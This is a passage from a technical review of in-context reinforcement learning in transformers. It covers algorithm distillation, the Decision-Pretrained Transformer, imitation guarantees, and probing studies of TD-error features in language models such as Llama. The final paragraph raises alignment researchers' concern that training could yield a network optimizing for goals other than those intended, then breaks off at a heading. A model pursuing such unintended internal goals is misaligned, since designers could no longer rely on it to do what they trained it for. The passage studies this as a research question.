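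In a follow-up test, they also let the score matrix compare features with rewards and stored values, and the same patterns emerged. But to speed up training, they added a term that gave 68% to 80% of each column's attention to the column itself. This term built in much of the concentration that the model had to learn in the main experiment. The value matrix was also still restricted. None of these softmax experiments left every entry of both matrices free, as the original linear experiment did.

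### Regret as the training loss

The results so far concern prediction. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a training loss for decisions, based on regret. An agent's regret is the difference between its total loss and the total loss of the best single decision in hindsight. According to Wang, Chandra and Zhang, Park, Liu and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer that minimises this regret-based loss carries out follow-the-regularized-leader, a known algorithm.

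At each step, this algorithm picks the decision that would have had the lowest total loss so far, plus a penalty that keeps the decision from changing too sharply. Suppose the loss of a decision x in round i is gᵢ·x and the penalty is ‖x‖²/(2η). Without further constraints, the next decision is

x = −η Σ gᵢ

This is a sum over the history whose targets, unlike TD's, don't need to be updated with new estimates, so a single attention layer can compute it.

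The regret result has an advantage over the NEU theorems because its loss directly measures how good the decisions are. A network that always did nothing would not minimise this loss merely by having a zero gradient. But the result describes only the optimum, not how training would reach it, and Wang, Chandra and Zhang say there is no empirical evidence that training finds these parameters.

### Training on a teacher's updates

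A more direct way to obtain a particular algorithm is to train the network on that algorithm's updates. Liang and Lai, and separately Mo and colleagues, prove that this training converges exponentially fast if the parameters start close enough to the right ones.

A case with two parameters shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a one-layer network already has the TD(0) pattern, with p in the corner of P and −cI in Q. Its update is pc times the TD direction. If the teacher uses a step size of α, the average squared error between the two updates is proportional to (pc − α)². Under gradient descent with very small steps, the gap pc − α shrinks at a relative rate proportional to p² + c². This rate is almost constant near the solution, so the gap decays exponentially there. If training starts at p = c = 0, the rate is zero and the parameters never change. If it starts with p = −c, both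 parameters shrink towards zero and the network ends up making no update.

In this small case, almost every other starting point leads to the solution, so training can usually work even when a theorem guarantees only local convergence. But with several layers and all entries free, the error is a much more complicated function of the parameters, and a local theorem does not establish whether a random start is close enough to converge. The linear experiments did succeed from small random weights, without a teacher, although no theorem yet explains why.

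As in other supervised pretraining, the teacher's algorithm determines the training signal. Only a network that reproduces the teacher's update can reach zero error on every prompt, so the remaining step is to show that gradient descent can recover that update.

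## Algorithm distillation and what imitating a learner guarantees

Algorithm distillation trains a transformer to imitate a reinforcement-learning algorithm from only its actions, not its value estimates, gradients or parameter changes. Even so, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* that the trained network improves at new tasks while its parameters stay frozen. It is much less clear that the network does this by running a reinforcement-learning update, because several computations could predict the same actions.

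### From learning histories to a frozen agent

The method starts with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, called the source. Laskin and colleagues ran the source from scratch on many separate tasks and saved each run as a learning history:

h = (o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …)

Here o is what the agent observed, a is the action it took and r is the reward. A history begins with a beginner's mistakes and ends with near-optimal play. One transformer then learns to predict every action in every history from what came before it, by minimising

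−Σ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where the sum runs over tasks and time steps. Language models learn to predict the next word with the same type of loss. Rewards are part of the network's input, but nothing in the loss favours earning more of them.

In a new task the context starts empty. The network chooses an action, and the action, the resulting reward and the next observation go into the context. Once the context is full, the oldest entries drop out.

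The context has to span several episodes because the source's policy hardly changes within one. A network given only part of an episode can predict the next action well by working out the current policy and copying it. Over several episodes the policy improves, so predicting accurately requires a slightly better policy than the one in the context. Laskin and colleagues tested this by varying the context length. Near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes of context, and improvement first appeared at about one episode. A one-episode context still holds most of the previous episode when a new one begins.

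### Learning curves and the expert comparison

In most of the test tasks, the agent must find a hidden goal. In Dark Room, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and knows its own position but not the goal's. It has 20 steps per episode and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is at the goal. A harder version has a 17 × 17 grid and gives only one reward per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, so there are 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. In Watermaze, a three-dimensional version, the agent sees camera images and must find a hidden platform that can be anywhere in a continuous area.

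For the Dark tasks, Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 histories from A3C, which learns a policy and a value function together, with 100 copies of the agent running in parallel. For Watermaze, they collected 4,000 histories from DQN, which learns action values, with 16 copies. The transformer was small, with four layers of four attention heads each.

They tested the distilled network for 1,000 episodes on the Dark tasks and 160 on Watermaze, and averaged each return curve over 100 runs. The average return rose in every environment. For comparison, they trained RL² directly on reward for a billion steps. The distilled network matched RL²'s final performance on the Dark tasks and came within 13% of it on Watermaze.

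A second comparison, expert distillation, used the same architecture and context length but was trained only on data from policies that had finished learning. Its return stayed flat or fell in Dark Room, its harder version, and Watermaze. It rose slightly in Key-to-Door, where the random starting position sometimes put the agent close to the key. Laskin and colleagues explain that an expert never has to search, so the network had no examples of searching to imitate.

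Expert data can also teach a network to infer the goal from past actions and ignore the rewards, because an expert heads towards the goal from its first steps. In a new task, the network's own first steps aren't directed at the goal, but it can mistake them for an expert's. It may then keep returning to the same wrong location, because the expert data contain no failed episodes from which it could have learned to change course.

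Laskin and colleagues also filled the context with episodes from partly trained source agents. Expert distillation roughly maintained the level of performance in those episodes, while algorithm distillation improved until it was near-optimal, and improved faster when the episodes were better.

### Faster than the source

The distilled network needed far less experience than its source, although the source's final performance was slightly higher. Part of this gain comes from running the source as 100 parallel copies. Each copy's history shows improvement that came from the experience of all the copies, so a network that imitates one copy appears to learn faster.

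However, the gain did not depend on parallel copies. Laskin and colleagues trained a single-copy A3C agent on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes and kept every tenth episode. The network trained on these 200-episode histories again learned much faster than the A3C agents.

This speed is evidence that the network did not simply copy A3C's update. In a thinned history, each episode also reflects what A3C learned from nine omitted episodes. To predict it, the network has to learn more from each visible episode than A3C did. It could use a more efficient update, or knowledge of what the tasks have in common. A3C starts every task with no information about the key and the door, but the transformer has been trained on about two thousand examples.

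The network also needed many training tasks. With 18 or fewer Key-to-Door tasks, it showed no improvement on new ones. With 37 to 151 it improved somewhat, and it did best with 1,212 and 2,424. Even these larger sets are a minority of the 6,561 tasks, so most test tasks were new combinations of key and door positions. But the individual positions were familiar, because 1,212 tasks include each of the 81 key positions and each of the 81 door positions about 15 times on average.

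### Predicting the best action instead

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the network predicts. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) receives a set of interactions from a task and a query state, and learns to predict the best action in that state. The correct answers come from an optimal policy for each training task. The interactions don't need to show any learning and can even be random.

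A two-armed bandit, a task with no states and a choice between two arms at each step, illustrates what this training produces. In half of the training tasks, the first arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%. In the other half, these rates are reversed. If the prompt contains one reward from the first arm, there is an 80% chance that this arm is the better one, so the loss is lowest when the network chooses it with 80% probability. After a second reward from the same arm, that probability rises to 94%.

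If the network samples from these predictions, it chooses each arm with the probability that the arm is best. This is Thompson sampling, a long-established exploration method. The network was not trained to explore, and its exploration comes entirely from uncertainty about which arm is best.

A network distilled from the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) would respond differently to the same prompt. UCB chooses the arm with the highest optimistic estimate and tries every arm at least once, so after one reward from the first arm, the network should pick the second arm almost every time.

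For tasks with several steps, Thompson sampling becomes posterior sampling, which draws one task from those that fit the data and follows its optimal policy for a whole episode. Basic DPT only approximates this, because it samples every action separately. If the goal could be at either end of a corridor, basic DPT would step left or right at random each time and make little progress. In the theoretical version, Lee and colleagues also give the network the current episode's states and actions, and train it on episodes labelled with optimal actions. After one step left, the network acts as if the goal is on the left and keeps going that way. They prove that this version behaves exactly like posterior sampling if it fits its training distribution perfectly.

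The proof also requires that whatever produced the interactions in the prompt chose each action using only the earlier interactions, without hidden knowledge of the task. All data sources that meet this condition and cover the same possibilities lead to the same network. Expert demonstrations do not meet it, because an expert's actions reveal the answer.

In experiments with five-armed bandits, DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling. On linear bandits, where actions with similar features have similar rewards, it outperformed the version of Thompson sampling that supplied its training interactions. That version ignored the similarity between actions, but DPT learned to use it and came close to a specialised algorithm that was given the features. The theory supports this result, with a regret bound for DPT proportional to d√K for d features and K steps, compared with √(|A|K) for Thompson sampling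 over |A| unrelated actions.

Lee and colleagues also used a 10 × 10 Dark Room, with 80 goals for training and 20 held out. Given random interactions with an average return of 1.1, DPT achieved 61.5 on the held-out goals. Algorithm distillation did worse from the same kind of data, and it also learned more slowly when it collected its own. DPT still did better in a more direct comparison, where both methods learned from the same recorded runs of PPO, a standard policy-optimisation algorithm, and DPT's labels came from PPO's final policies instead of optimal ones.

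The theorem does not explain the success on held-out goals. Posterior sampling assigns zero probability to a task that never occurs in training, and the regret bound holds only if every test task could have occurred in training. The trained transformer must have generalised across neighbouring positions in the grid, which the algorithm in the proof does not do.

### What the network provably copies

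Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, analyse both methods together. In their framework, a context algorithm produces the interactions in the prompt, and an expert provides the actions that the network learns to predict. The expert may know things that the network does not. With enough data, the network approaches the expert's average behaviour given what the network can see:

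E[expert's action probabilities | history so far, current state]

In algorithm distillation, the expert is the algorithm that generated the context. It chooses actions using only the history, so the network learns to copy it. In DPT, the expert knows the task but the network does not, so the network learns to average the expert's action distribution over the possible tasks given the history, which gives Thompson sampling.

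Lin and colleagues bound the difference in total reward between the network and this target over T steps:

difference ≤ constant × T² √R × (√(log(NT/δ)/n) + √ε)

Here n is the number of training trajectories, N measures the size of the class of networks, ε measures how far the best network in that class is from the target, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. R measures the mismatch between the actions in the training prompts and those the target algorithm would take. This mismatch matters because at test time the prompt contains the network's own actions.

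R is 1, its minimum, for algorithm distillation, but it can be enormous for DPT. If the target always takes the same action and the training prompts contain uniformly random choices among five, then R = 5ᵀ, which is about 10¹⁴⁰ for 200 steps. If half of the training trajectories come from the target algorithm, R is at most 2. Lin and colleagues tested such mixtures on five-armed bandits and found, as expected, that regret rose as the target algorithm's share of the data fell. But even with purely random prompts, the network imitated Thompson sampling well for about the first 30 steps, much better than the bound guarantees.

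The guarantee is that the network imitates the target algorithm, so it also reproduces the target's weaknesses. In one bandit experiment, Thompson sampling did worse than UCB, and the DPT-style network performed like Thompson sampling.

The theorem covers algorithm distillation only when the network's input includes everything that determined the source's actions. Laskin and colleagues trained on windows shorter than a full history, and in the main experiments the input also left out what the other parallel copies had experienced. The best possible prediction is then an average over every situation that could have produced the window, including different tasks, stages of training and experience outside the window. Even a perfect imitator would have to infer the task and the source's progress. The network can learn faster than its source without contradicting the theorem, because thinning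 the histories changes the algorithm that the network has to imitate.

### LinUCB, Thompson sampling and UCB-VI inside a transformer

An imitation guarantee is useful only if some transformer can represent the target algorithm, so Lin and colleagues also construct transformers for three algorithms. The transformers use ReLU instead of softmax in their attention. Two of the three targets are slightly randomised versions of UCB algorithms.

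LinUCB is for linear bandits, where each action is a vector a and its expected reward is a·w for an unknown w. It scores each action by

a·ŵ + β √(aᵀV⁻¹a), where V = λI + Σ aⱼaⱼᵀ

The first term is the predicted reward, with ŵ from ridge regression on past actions and rewards. The second is a bonus for actions unlike those already tried. The constructed transformer fits ŵ by accelerated gradient descent, which adds momentum to gradient descent and reduces the required depth from roughly T layers to roughly √T. As in the earlier constructions, the layers refine an estimate step by step, but here they do so by ordinary regression on immediate rewards, without bootstrapping.

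Thompson sampling for the same problem also needs the square root of a covariance matrix to draw plausible values of w. Lin and colleagues show that a transformer can approximate this too, again with roughly √T layers.

UCB-VI is for tasks with states. Unlike TD, it first estimates the transition probabilities from counts. It then adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and calculates values backwards from the end of the episode. The transformer matches the randomised UCB-VI exactly. For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, it has 2H + 8 layers and a number of attention heads proportional to HS²A.

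Wang and colleagues criticised these constructions as overly complicated and not shown to emerge from pretraining. The size of the construction needed for Dark Room supports the first criticism. With 20 steps, 81 positions and five actions, UCB-VI would need 48 layers and on the order of 650,000 heads. The transformer that Laskin and colleagues trained had four layers with four heads each, so it was not using this construction.

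Four layers are also too few for simple one-step TD from a blank start, since each would carry a reward back only one step and a corner of the room is eight steps from the centre. But the network could use knowledge of the grid as a shortcut, or use its past actions as a record of what it had already worked out.

On the second complaint, Lin and colleagues provide some evidence about behaviour but none about parameters. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 100,000 LinUCB trajectories of 200 steps, with ten actions, and its regret was close to LinUCB's. When they distilled UCB on a five-armed bandit, the transformer's regret curve overlapped with UCB's. Their theory does not explain this success. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the imitation error in their LinUCB bound would fall to the level of LinUCB's own regret only with about T^6.5 A³ trajectories, where T is the number of steps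 and A the number of actions. For the LinUCB experiment, that is about 10¹⁸ trajectories.

The guarantee also applies only to tasks like those in training. A constructed transformer approximates its algorithm on any input of the permitted size, but a trained one only has to match it on typical training inputs. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues found that their networks generalised poorly to different reward distributions and to longer runs. Lin and colleagues leave open which algorithm the trained networks implement.

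### Three explanations for a rising curve

A network whose return rises in a new task could be doing at least three things:

- **Update rule:** it uses rewards to adjust a policy or value estimate by a general procedure, which should also work on unfamiliar kinds of task.
- **Task inference:** it works out which of a known family of tasks it faces and then acts accordingly.
- **Learned schedule:** it has learned how a typical learner's behaviour changes during training. It recognises the stage in its context and acts like a learner at a slightly later stage.

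Dark Room needs very little learning. A network could return to the place where it last received a reward, or wander if the context contains no reward. Once the network has found the goal, this rule collects a reward on an average of about 16 of the 20 steps. The rule needs no value estimates, and it would be useless in a task that didn't involve returning to a fixed place.

Such a rule would still produce a smooth average learning curve. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of finding the goal in each episode and, once it has found it, goes straight there in every later one. Each run is flat until it jumps to near-optimal performance, but the average over many runs rises gradually, because 65% of the runs have found the goal after 10 episodes and 88% after 20. We therefore can't tell from the published averages whether individual agents improved gradually.

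Watermaze is a better test in some respects. Its goals lie in a continuous area, so the network cannot have memorised all of them, and it has to recognise places from images. But once the network can navigate, the same rule applies. Key-to-Door adds a second location, and the agent must visit the two in order, but a single successful episode still reveals everything the agent needs to know.

All these tasks can also be learned with a short memory. In a task with random transitions, an agent might need hundreds of observations to estimate the transition probabilities, and the early ones would drop out of the context before it had enough. A rising learning curve in Dark Room is therefore weak evidence that the same network could learn such a task.

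The imitation loss also rewards learning a schedule of improvement. If the context shows a beginner, the most accurate prediction is another beginner's action, even if the context already reveals the goal. In the experiment with partly trained agents, better episodes in the context led to faster improvement, which is consistent with this. The evidence would be stronger if all the contexts had already shown the goal, because a network that relied only on task inference should then have gone straight to it.

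The best evidence that the distilled network learned an update rule comes from a bandit experiment by Laskin and colleagues, with ten arms, 100 trials and UCB as the source algorithm. During training, reward was more likely under the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time, and this was reversed during testing in favor of the even-numbered arms. The distilled network did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed tasks, and better than RL².

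We should expect this result from a network that copied UCB's rule, because UCB chooses an arm from each arm's number of pulls and average reward, regardless of whether the arm's number is odd. RL² learned from reward, and favouring odd arms earned more reward during training. But even arms were sometimes better during training, so a network that inferred the task would start with odds of about 19 to 1 in favour of odd arms, and a run of rewards from an even arm could overturn them. The result makes it more likely that the distilled network learned an update rule for this bandit, but it does not rule out task inference, and it is weak evidence about the networks distilled from A3C.

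### Tests that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions when an experimenter changes the context or the task:

| Change | Update rule | Task inference | Learned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow single runs after the first reward | Speed depends on the rule | Jumps to near-optimal play | Improves gradually, even with the goal known |
| Set every reward in the context to zero | No lasting improvement | Keeps searching | Still acts more and more like a trained agent |
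| Fill the context with confident but unrewarded behaviour | Moves away from it | Rules out those goals | Continues it |
| Swap the effects of left and right | Recovers with experience | Fails if training had no such tasks | Fails if training had no such tasks |

A real network may combine these mechanisms. For example, it could infer the goal from rewards but follow a schedule for how directly it walks there. The reward test would detect such a schedule, and the swapped controls would show whether the network also has a general learning rule. Laskin and colleagues varied the context's length and the skill of the agent that filled it, but not the rewards in it. Lee and colleagues tested DPT with unfamiliar dynamics in a simple task and report that it generalised, which is hard to explain by inference over a fixed list of training tasks.

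A variant by Zisman and colleagues instead removes learning from the training data by using histories from a single optimal policy with added noise, which are much easier to collect. If a network trained on these histories improves in context, it cannot have copied the source's update rule, because the source never learned. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared this variant with ordinary algorithm distillation in a Dark Room task with safety costs. The network trained on noisy histories failed to generalise to tasks outside its training distribution, which the paper attributes to the lack of real learning dynamics in its data.

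This suggests that a model learns something from genuine learning histories that it does not learn from a schedule of declining noise. But the datasets also differ in that a noisy expert tends to move towards the goal before it has received any reward, so its actions reveal the goal, as in expert distillation. A fairer comparison would use artificial histories in which the agent searches without knowing the goal and improves only after finding it.

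### Value tokens, longer memory and training on reward

Later variants mostly extend the method without settling which explanation is right. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a value estimate to the context as an extra token. The token is trained to match the estimated return of the source's checkpoint, a saved version of its policy, rather than the exact value of each state, so the method is less close to in-context TD than it sounds. The token is a rough measure of how good the policy in the context is. If adding it helps, the reason may be that the network no longer has to infer the stage of learning, which fits a learned schedule at least as well as an update rule.

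Other work addresses the limited context. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) replaces the transformer with Mamba, an architecture that processes long sequences with less computation. It also reports that thinning the histories too much makes in-context learning unstable, while thinning them too little requires more computation and can slow learning. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) still identifies dependence on a long context as an obstacle in complex tasks, where decisions suffer if the relevant experience is too far back.

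A longer memory would make an update rule more useful, because the network could collect the evidence that a random environment requires. It would also make task inference more accurate, so better scores alone would not be enough to tell which of the two the network is using. Harder tasks may make it easier to tell. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) includes algorithm distillation in a benchmark where the agent has to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, so the network has to learn how a partner behaves, and returning to a remembered location would not be enough.

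None of these changes removes the limit of imitation. Lin and colleagues point out that a network trained on recorded data can at best match its target algorithm, but one that interacts with the environment and learns from reward could surpass it. RL² learns this way, with mixed results in these comparisons. Algorithm distillation approached RL²'s performance on Watermaze, but RL² did worse on the reversed bandit and finished below DPT in Lee and colleagues' Dark Room.

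Training on reward does not favour an update rule for its own sake. The best agent for a known distribution of tasks uses everything the tasks have in common, infers the rest from its context and explores only as much as is worthwhile. On a narrow distribution, this means working out which task it faces. In the reversed bandit, what helped RL² in training hurt it when the tasks changed. A general update rule becomes the better solution only when the tasks vary so much that little else carries over, as in the experiments where Wang and colleagues saw TD emerge.

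Agents with different internal computations can act alike on every task in a test, so behavioural tests can narrow down which computation an agent uses but may not identify it. *From memories to maps* (2025) therefore studies the mechanisms inside transformers that learn in context, using grids and branching mazes to see how the transformers' strategies depend on the structure of the environment.

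## What has been found inside trained agents and language models

Researchers can check directly whether a small linear transformer implements a particular algorithm by comparing its weights with weights constructed to implement that algorithm. For larger networks, they instead look in the activations for quantities the algorithm would need.

The usual tool is a probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity from the network's activations. If the probe works on new tasks, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations or block attention to part of the input and see whether the output changes.

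### A navigation agent that does not use TD

*From memories to maps* used both methods on three-layer Decision-Pretrained Transformers. Each context token held one complete transition, and the query state came last. One network had to reach a hidden goal in a 5 × 5 grid, and another had to find a reward at the end of one branch in tree mazes with up to 127 states. The states had new random features in every task, so neither network could recognise states from training.

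In the grid, the transformer needed only one reward in its context to earn a near-maximal return. Q-learning, a form of TD that learns the values of actions, did worse even though it trained on the same transitions until its TD error converged. Results from the tree mazes suggest one reason. Q-learning with a table of values did about as well as the transformer from states that the recorded trajectory visited before any reward. It did worse from states visited only after the last reward, because the recorded path never led from them to a reward. The transformer apparently inferred that moves can be reversed, which TD cannot learn from a path recorded in one direction.

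In the grid, the network seems to have represented geometry, which correlates with value, rather than value itself. A linear probe recovered the query state's value with high accuracy, but it was even more accurate when the value depended on the straight-line distance to the goal instead of the number of moves. For example, a state four squares to the right of the goal and a state two squares to the right and two up are both four moves away, so they have the same true value, but their straight-line distances are 4 and 2.8. In the tree mazes, the probe recovered values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide the agent through the maze.

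The networks didn't plan a route at decision time either. Planning would require the transitions between the query state and the goal, but the networks' decisions depended mainly on tokens near the two ends of the route, and blocking the query's attention to the states in between did not stop them from choosing correctly.

The paper proposes a different strategy for each environment. In the grid, the network arranges the transitions into a map, finds the direction from the query to the goal and moves that way. By the second layer, probes could recover this direction, as well as the position with an error of less than one square. Blocking attention to tokens near the query or the goal harmed decisions when done in that layer, but not in the other two. The strategy also explains how the network found shortcuts. After seeing only a roundabout route, it took the shortest one in more than 60%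 of tests, compared with 2% for random moves.

In a full tree, the best move is towards the root except in the six states on the path from the root to the reward. The network appears to tag the context tokens on this path. In the last layer, the query needed to attend only to tokens on the path that contained its own state. When it could attend only to tokens off the path, the network's decisions became worse.

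The context tokens cannot use information from the query, so the network must tag them without information about where the agent will start. The paper's argument against planning therefore applies only to a route search at decision time, because joining transitions backwards from the goal is itself a kind of planning. The blocking experiments provide causal evidence about which tokens the network needs. The evidence about what information it uses from those tokens is weaker, because it comes mostly from probes, and blocking a token removes all the information in it.

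These tasks also put little pressure on the networks to learn TD. Every grid had the same layout, and the linear transformers had not learned TD when every task had the same dynamics. The tree mazes varied, but the same simple rule gives the right move in most states.

### Language models that improve from numerical rewards

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can improve from rewards without being specially trained to do so. They asked a model to attempt the same task repeatedly and put its earlier attempts and their numerical rewards in the prompt.

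One task was the Game of 24, which requires combining four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when its attempts were independent and 47% with Self-Refine, in which the model writes criticism of its own answers. GPT-4.1 also supplied the rewards by scoring each step of its own solutions.

Song and colleagues used three of their controls to test whether the model relied on the rewards and the history. They set every reward to zero, kept only the last three attempts, or asked for a different answer each time without showing any rewards. Performance fell in all three cases. The last control matters most because it shows that varying the answers does not explain the improvement.

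Song and colleagues call this a "duck test" and conclude that the model carries out reinforcement learning in its forward pass. Xie and colleagues make a similar inference from the way agents improve with longer contexts. The controls show that the rewards matter, but a model could also improve by finding its best attempt and changing it slightly. In the creative-writing task, each attempt received a single reward at the end, so the model could improve by comparing complete attempts, without estimating the value of any intermediate state.

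Another test makes it unlikely that the model was only searching through what it had learned in training. GPT-4.1 mini was given the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and tried to write their abstracts. The reward was ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. After 200 attempts the score was 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts. The rewards clearly helped, but the model could have improved just by keeping words that raised the score or by writing longer abstracts.

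Song and colleagues also examined attention in Qwen3-32B during the creative-writing task. They randomly labelled earlier attempts with a reward of 1 or 10 and compared the model's attention with its attention when every label was 1. Of the 2,048 attention heads they tested, 597 showed a significant correlation between attention to an attempt and its label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 249 attended more to attempts with high rewards and 348 to those with low rewards.

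Because the labels were random, these correlations are evidence that the labels changed the model's attention. But the changes may be very small. With 500 observations per head, a correlation as small as 0.09 is statistically significant, though it accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Some heads might also respond to the number 10 regardless of what it stands for. Song and colleagues did not alter the heads to see whether doing so affected the model's next response.

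### Features that track TD errors in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors directly. They mainly studied Llama 3 70B, an 80-layer language model trained to predict text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of each layer. This is a small network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few features, ideally with one clear meaning each. They then compared the features with the TD errors of a Q-learning algorithm:

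δ = R + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, and the target assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state.

In the first task, a text game, Llama chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, chose again and received points. Each of the 100 runs had 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven. Llama scored well above chance, while the smaller 8B version scored roughly at chance. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices significantly better than a version of Q-learning that ignored future rewards, but the difference was small. The negative log-likelihood, which is lower for a better fit, was 2,729 for Q-learning and 2,864 for the other version. Over the roughly 4,600 choices Llama made itself, Q-learning gave the typical choice only about 1.03 times the probability that the other version did.

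The feature that best matched the TD error was in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58, so the TD error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. Like the TD error, the feature jumped when the rewards or transitions changed partway through a game. However, the researchers made a high correlation more likely by choosing the best match across all layers and by averaging the TD error over the last four transitions, which they did partly because it fitted the activations well.

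To test whether Llama used this feature, Demircan and colleagues set it to zero before each choice. Llama's scores fell significantly, and Q-learning predicted its choices less well. As a control, they zeroed the least correlated feature in the same layer, which did not make the choices less like Q-learning. Both tests replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors cannot explain the difference. But the control feature may have been unrelated to the game, in which case removing it would do little anyway. A stronger control would be an equally active feature that tracks something else about the game, such as the last reward.

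In the second task, Llama read the moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid and predicted their next moves. It predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones. But removing the rewards lowered the probability it gave to the correct move by less than ten percentage points, and had no effect while the agents were still exploring. Llama could therefore predict many moves from the earlier moves alone. When Demircan and colleagues set to zero four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error, Llama's predictions became significantly worse. Removing control features had very little effect.

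A simpler explanation would be that Llama looks up what the agent did in the same state in its best episode. In the 5 × 5 grid, this rule's predictions were very similar to Llama's. In a 7 × 7 grid with random starting positions, the rule's accuracy stayed near chance, while Llama still learned to predict the agent's moves.

This rules out simple look-up, but not every alternative to TD. The prompt gives positions as coordinates, so Llama could infer the goal's location and predict moves towards it. In an open grid, action values also depend on the distance to the goal, so features that represent distance would correlate with those values. The value probe in *From memories to maps* was misleading for the same reason.

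The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 words arranged in three clusters and predicted the next word. The researchers compared its features with the successor representation, the expected discounted number of future visits to each state, which TD can learn by counting visits instead of rewards. The features correlated more strongly with the successor representation than with the transition frequencies (0.62 against 0.49). They also correlated more strongly with the successor representation's TD error than with a measure of surprise based on those frequencies (0.60 against 0.18). Setting the best-matching feature in layer 64 to zero reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the highest possible was 25%.

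However, a network can calculate the successor representation without TD. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities, the successor representation is

(I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

A network that counts transitions could add up this series without computing a TD error. The TD error can also be hard to distinguish from other signals. At the start, when every estimate is zero, it only marks the word that the walk is leaving, which a language model might represent for many other reasons.

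Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B had features that correlated with TD errors and values about as well as Llama's. But both models were worse than Llama at the apple-and-orange game, and Q-learning predicted their choices less accurately. A model can therefore have these features without behaving much like a Q-learner. The causal evidence comes only from Llama, since the results for the other two models cover only behaviour and correlations.

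### Why tracking the TD error is not the same as running TD

Demircan and colleagues conclude that language models implement TD learning, but acknowledge that they have not found the circuit that computes the errors and updates the values. We therefore know that Llama has features that resemble TD errors, but we don't know whether it computes them from value estimates or uses them to update those estimates.

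A correlation between a network's internal feature and the TD error does not establish that the network computes TD errors or that it learns from them. If the value estimates barely change and are similar across states, the TD error is nearly the reward minus a constant, so a feature that tracks only the reward would correlate strongly with it. A network could also compute TD errors without using them to learn. For example, it could work out values by counting transitions and then compare them with what happened.

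If a network makes worse choices when a feature is set to zero, that is stronger evidence, but it still doesn't establish what update, if any, the network performs. The feature could be a signal that something unexpected has happened, which the network uses to detect that the game has changed and to give recent episodes more weight. Removing it would then make the network's choices worse even if the network never updated a value.

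TD makes more precise predictions about what should happen when a researcher changes the error. In the earlier two-state example, the estimates after one layer are 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and the TD error of the transition A→B is 0.25. Changing only this error before the second layer of the constructed network has these effects:

| Change to the error of A→B | Next estimate for A | Next estimate for B |
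|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0.75 |
| Multiplied by −10 | −1.25 | 0.75 |

A's estimate moves in proportion to the error, and B's is unaffected because the two states share no features.

Demircan and colleagues also multiplied Llama's TD feature by −10, after which features in later layers correlated less with the action values and TD errors. But many kinds of disruption would weaken these correlations. The evidence for TD would be much stronger if the value of an action fell after a better-than-expected outcome, by an amount proportional to the change in the error, and Llama then chose that action less often.

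The inputs to the error can be tested in a similar way. Raising the reward or the discounted value of the next state should raise the TD error equally, and raising the value of the current state should lower it by the same amount. A feature that tracks surprise would often fail this test, because it can increase for both good and bad surprises. To test for bootstrapping, a researcher could keep the rewards unchanged, raise the network's estimate for the next state, and check whether a later layer raises the estimate for the current one.

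The effect of such a change on later layers could also help to identify the algorithm. In the word task, Demircan and colleagues removed the feature that best matched the TD error from one layer, but features that correlated with the error reappeared soon after that layer. We would expect this from the softmax construction, which recalculates the errors in every layer, but not from the original linear one, where the change would carry over to later layers. However, the features could also have reappeared because Llama stored the same information in more than one place.

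A model's final value estimates may not be enough to determine whether it uses TD. With a separate feature for each state, batch TD run to convergence gives the same values as counting the transitions and solving the Bellman equation. The intermediate estimates are more informative, because under one-step TD the effect of a reward travels back only one transition per layer. Researchers could look for this pattern by reading out the estimates for states at different distances from the reward after every layer.

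*From memories to maps* measured something similar in its tree mazes, using a probe for whether each token was on the path to the reward. The probe's accuracy improved first for tokens near the reward and far from it, and later for those in between. If the information had only spread backwards from the reward, as in TD(0), accuracy should have improved last for the most distant tokens. But the path is only six steps long, so any state more than six steps from the reward must be off the path. The network could label those states correctly just by detecting that they were far away, so the early improvement there doesn't rule out a backward spread along the path.

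## Could an agent run reward-driven optimization inside its forward pass?

A network that performs TD in its forward pass runs a learning algorithm that nobody wrote into it. Since at least 2019, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have been concerned that training might produce a network that itself optimizes for something, possibly something other than what it was trained for. Whether in-context reinforcement learning is an example of this depends partly on how we define an optimizer and partly on premises, some of which have much more evidence than others.

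### The definition and three test cases

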